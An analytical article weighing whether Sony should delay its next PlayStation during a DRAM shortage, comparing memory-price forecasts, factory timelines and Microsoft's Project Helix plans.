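**Fitting less memory** would make every console cheaper to build. GDDR7 chips come in sizes of 2 and 3 gigabytes. If the rumoured 30 gigabytes means ten 3-gigabyte chips, Sony could use ten 2-gigabyte chips instead and keep the same connections to the processor. At $12 per gigabyte, that would save $120 per console, and halving the storage would save another $160.

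However, 20 gigabytes is only 4 more than the PS5 has, and developers would be limited to that amount for the console's whole life, even if memory became cheap a year after launch. Software could make up for some of the missing memory. Sony and AMD have discussed using machine learning to upscale lower-resolution images and compress game data. Corsetti (2026), in *Xbox CEO to lower Project Helix price*, considered the same approach for Microsoft's next console and found it unclear how much memory a company could remove before performance suffered. Sony could cut storage more safely, because players can add a larger drive later.

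### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The most detailed recent forecast comes from a presentation that TrendForce gave in Seoul on 18 November 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce expected the price of general-purpose DRAM to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly each half-year. The last column shows what the forecast implies for the overall price level:

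| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price level (Oct–Dec 2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2027 | 5–10% | 105–110 |
| Apr–Jun 2027 | 3–8% | 108–119 |
| Jul–Sep 2027 | 0–5% | 108–125 |
| Oct–Dec 2027 | 0–5% | 108–131 |

Pritchard reports that TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028. Counterpoint forecast that prices would stabilise around the middle of 2027. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026). It thought the memory market would grow through 2028 and might shrink in 2029.

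Others expect the shortage to last longer. Chipmakers expect it to end years later than TrendForce expects, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026). TechSpot found that some expect supply to stabilise in 2028, while others expect it to remain tight into the 2030s. The market researcher IDC (2026) expected the imbalance to continue beyond 2027 in key parts of the market, and the industry sources cited by Han in October thought the supply gap would widen in 2027.

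Chipmakers know their own orders best, but they also benefit when customers fear a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. TrendForce has less to gain from predicting either a long or a short shortage, but its forecasts also call for caution because the ones it made in autumn 2025 were much too low.

Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* cites a Nikkei report that DRAM output needs to grow by 12% a year to meet demand, and Counterpoint's estimate that it is growing by only 7.5%. Those rates point to a shortage that gets worse in 2027, but they are hard to reconcile with the 60% figure. If chipmakers were meeting only 60% of demand, they would need to produce two-thirds more, not 12% more.

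### What Microsoft's price notice predicted

When Microsoft raised Xbox prices in June 2026, it wrote in its notice that memory prices had risen more than 2.5 times and that "we expect another doubling by the fall of 2027". Push Square's *Worrying News for PS6, as Memory Prices Tipped to Double* (2026) reported the forecast as a doubling by the end of 2027.

Together, those two increases would bring prices to about five times their starting level. In a message to staff quoted in IBTimes UK's *Xbox Layoffs Imminent?*, Sharma similarly expected storage for the 2027 holiday season to cost "over 5x the prices we paid only two years earlier".

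But according to Sharma, storage already cost more than four times its old price, so reaching five times would take a further rise of about 25%, not a doubling. Microsoft's two statements therefore agree on the eventual price level but imply very different increases after June 2026.

TrendForce's figures fall between the two. If its estimates for the second half of 2026 and its forecasts for 2027 are right, DRAM will cost 34–69% more in the third quarter of 2027 than it did in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's forecast is also five months older and covers storage as well as DRAM.

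Push Square concluded from the notice that there was no guarantee 2028 or 2029 would be better for Sony. That is true, but Microsoft made no prediction about either year.

### When will new factories open?

Prices are unlikely to fall much until chipmakers can produce more. Around the end of 2025, the three largest DRAM makers had announced these plans, and any of the dates may have moved since:

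| Factory | Planned date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, first factory in Yongin, South Korea | construction complete in the first half of 2027 |
| Micron, first new factory in Idaho | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung, fifth factory in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | in operation in 2028 |
| Micron, second new factory in Idaho | in operation by the end of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | supply from 2030 |

A factory produces few chips when it first opens because the company has to install and adjust the machines, and each wafer then takes months to process. TrendForce doesn't expect the new capacity to increase production meaningfully until the second half of 2027, or to add substantial output until 2028. It had given a similar date in the spring, when Tom's Hardware reported that large volumes were unlikely before late 2027 or 2028.

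Even then, chipmakers can use the new wafers for HBM or server memory instead of GDDR7. IDC says the big producers are deliberately limiting supply and putting profit ahead of volume. Chinese companies may add supply. EconoTimes reported in November that most of the capacity planned in China should be available within two years and might push DRAM contract prices down.

### How quickly can memory prices fall?

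Memory prices have collapsed before. In September 2018, after two years of shortage, PC makers paid a little over $8 for a standard 1-gigabyte DDR4 chip, according to DRAMeXchange's contract prices. By July 2019 they paid about $3. Cloud companies had bought more memory than they needed and cut their orders, just as chipmakers were bringing extra capacity into use.

At the illustrative prices above, a 60% fall would cut the next PlayStation's memory bill from $680 to $272. DRAM would still cost at least twice as much as in autumn 2025, because contract prices had risen to at least five times their level then by the third quarter of 2026.

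Chipmakers and some analysts argue that AI has ended this pattern of boom and bust. Mochizuki describes a growing view that the industry is in a "super-cycle", a rise in demand so large that chipmakers cannot overbuild as they used to. Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

Another difference is the spread of long-term contracts, which could make prices less volatile, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). EconoTimes reported in November that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM agreement starting in 2027. TechInsights also reports that the industry increasingly expects chipmakers' profit margins to settle above their past averages, so the next low in prices could be higher than the last.

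The same figures also support the opposite view. TechInsights expected the three big chipmakers to generate about $1.3 trillion in spare cash from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, with about 65% more in 2026 alone than in the entire previous decade. With this much money, they can afford to build many factories at once, as they did before earlier busts. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) noted in July that all three had new factories on the way.

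Demand also depends heavily on a few customers. TrendForce forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would grow from 47% to 68%. Their spending on memory would therefore more than double in a year. If investors or lenders became unwilling to fund this, chipmakers would lose orders from their largest customers, as they did in 2018. In *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*, Zafar (2026) reported that cloud companies were already returning to capital markets to fund their projects.

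Memory prices will probably fall in 2028 or 2029, because new factories will be producing by then and the spending can hardly keep doubling. They are much less likely to return to 2025 levels in those years.

### Why a year's delay might save little

For a November 2028 launch, Sony might settle its memory prices between late 2027 and the spring of 2028, close to when TrendForce expects prices to peak. It would need millions of consoles ready by launch, and console makers often agree on memory prices two to four quarters ahead.

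For a November 2027 launch, Sony would settle prices between late 2026 and the spring of 2027, before the last of the forecast increases. DRAM could cost up to 10% more at the end of 2027 than in the second quarter, so it would have to fall by up to 9% in early 2028 just to return to that level. A console launched in November 2029 would benefit much more from any fall in 2028.

A console launched in 2027 would also get cheaper to build over time, because Sony would go on making it for seven years or more and the later units would contain cheaper memory. Waiting would therefore save money only on the consoles Sony would otherwise have sold before prices fell. Sony could reduce that expense without a delay by making fewer consoles at first. Push Square reported that Sony had hinted at doing this with the PS5 at Christmas 2026, to limit the effect on its profit.

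### What would waiting cost Sony?

A delay would force Sony to rely for longer on the PS5, whose sales are already falling. Sony's games division has been earning more from its existing players, so an extra year would cost it less than in earlier generations. That cost will rise if those players begin to spend less or move to PCs.

Layden has suggested that Sony make the PS5 cheaper instead, arguing in November that a $300 PS5 would be more innovative than a $1,200 PS6, according to GamingBolt's *Sony Making Another PS5 for $300 is More Innovative*. But that console would also need cheaper memory. At the illustrative middle prices, the PS5's 16 gigabytes of DRAM and a terabyte of flash would alone cost $512.

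A delay would create a different problem for developers. Large games take years to make, so studios planning for a 2027 console have already chosen how detailed their worlds should be. If the console comes later, they can hold the game back and keep paying their staff, or spend extra time making it run on the PS5. Other studios may welcome a delay. Many publishers have laid off staff and cancelled games, and GamesRadar+'s *The PS6 doesn't have a release date yet, Sony CEO says* noted that a new console would stretch their teams further. Push Square pointed out that games released for both consoles would also help Sony through a slow launch.

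Work on the processor is well advanced, if KeplerL2 is right that engineers have sent the design to the factory. Push Square presumed that Sony had also booked manufacturing slots and might have to pay to move them. The chip would not get faster during a delay, so if Sony launched in 2029, players would compare a design completed in 2026 with PC graphics cards three years newer. Sony would also take longer to start recouping its extra spending on the console, which is at least ¥60 billion in the year to March 2027.

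### Project Helix, the next Xbox

A delay would be riskier if Microsoft launched first. Microsoft announced its next console, codenamed Project Helix, earlier in 2026 and has confirmed that the console will also run PC games. *Next-Gen Xbox Project Helix Targets 2028 Release, $1,200 to $1,800 Price* (Jawad, 2026) cites an October Fortune report that Microsoft was aiming for the 2028 holiday season and a price of $1,200 to $1,800, and was considering a subsidy. GamingBolt's *Next Xbox Console Planned for Holiday 2028, “Next-Generation Handheld” Coming in 2027* adds that a handheld would come first, in 2027.

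Microsoft has not announced a launch date for its next console. On 17 November, GAMINGbible's *Xbox teases next-gen console as Project Helix confirms major feature* (2026) still gave the expected launch as 2027 or 2028. AMD has confirmed that the console's chip will be ready for mass production in 2027. If Fortune's date is right, Microsoft is prepared to launch the console about a year after the chip is ready.

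The memory shortage has disrupted Microsoft's plans too. Matthew Ball, Xbox's chief strategy officer, said in June that the cost of parts was forcing the company to rethink both Helix and how it sells consoles, according to Wccftech's *Xbox Strategy Chief Admits Component Crisis Is Forcing a Total Rethink*. Gizmodo's *Xbox CEO Admits the Console Arms Race Has Gone Too Far* reported that Sharma told Fortune it was "hard to imagine that mass audiences can afford thousands of dollars" for a console generation.

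Sony is better placed than Microsoft to sell a console at a loss. It takes a share of every game bought on PlayStation, while Corsetti notes that Helix is meant to be open to competing stores. If a Helix owner buys a game from Steam, Valve gets the store's share and Microsoft has less income to offset the loss on the console.

If Microsoft's Helix arrives in late 2028, Sony can wait until then without giving Microsoft a head start, but waiting until 2029 would give Microsoft a lead of a year. Microsoft had a similar lead when the Xbox 360 came out in 2005 and the PlayStation 3 in 2006. Those two consoles sold in similar numbers, whereas the PlayStation 2 had outsold the first Xbox by more than six to one. The early launch and the PS3's high price both helped Microsoft close the gap. A Helix priced at $1,200 or more would be much less of a threat than the Xbox 360, which started at $299.

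### When would waiting be the better choice?

How far memory prices must fall to justify a delay depends on how much profit Sony would lose by waiting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's delay would reduce its profit by ¥100 billion, or about $670 million. Spread over 7.8 million consoles, that is about $85 each, or 13% of a $680 memory bill. To offset that loss, memory would have to be at least 13% cheaper for a 2028 launch than for a 2027 one. If prices first rise by another 10% in the second half of 2027, they would have to fall by about 21% from their peak.

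Sony would need that price drop by about the spring of 2028, while it was still negotiating prices. This is possible, since DDR4 contract prices fell by about a quarter between September 2018 and January 2019. But TrendForce expects the new factories to add substantial output only during 2028, so a drop that early would probably require cloud companies to cut their orders.

Waiting until 2028 is the better choice if Sony expects such a fall, if it would otherwise sell the console at a heavy loss, and if PS5 owners keep spending. It also makes sense if Sony cannot get enough memory for a proper launch in 2027, whatever the price. Waiting until 2029 would make sense only if prices were still falling quickly in late 2028 and Microsoft had also delayed Helix or priced it too high for most players.

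Launching in 2027 is better if memory prices are likely to level off and stay high, as chipmakers predict, because a later console would cost just as much to build. It is also better if enough players will pay about $1,000, because Sony could sell them a limited number of consoles without a large loss and lower the price once memory became cheaper.
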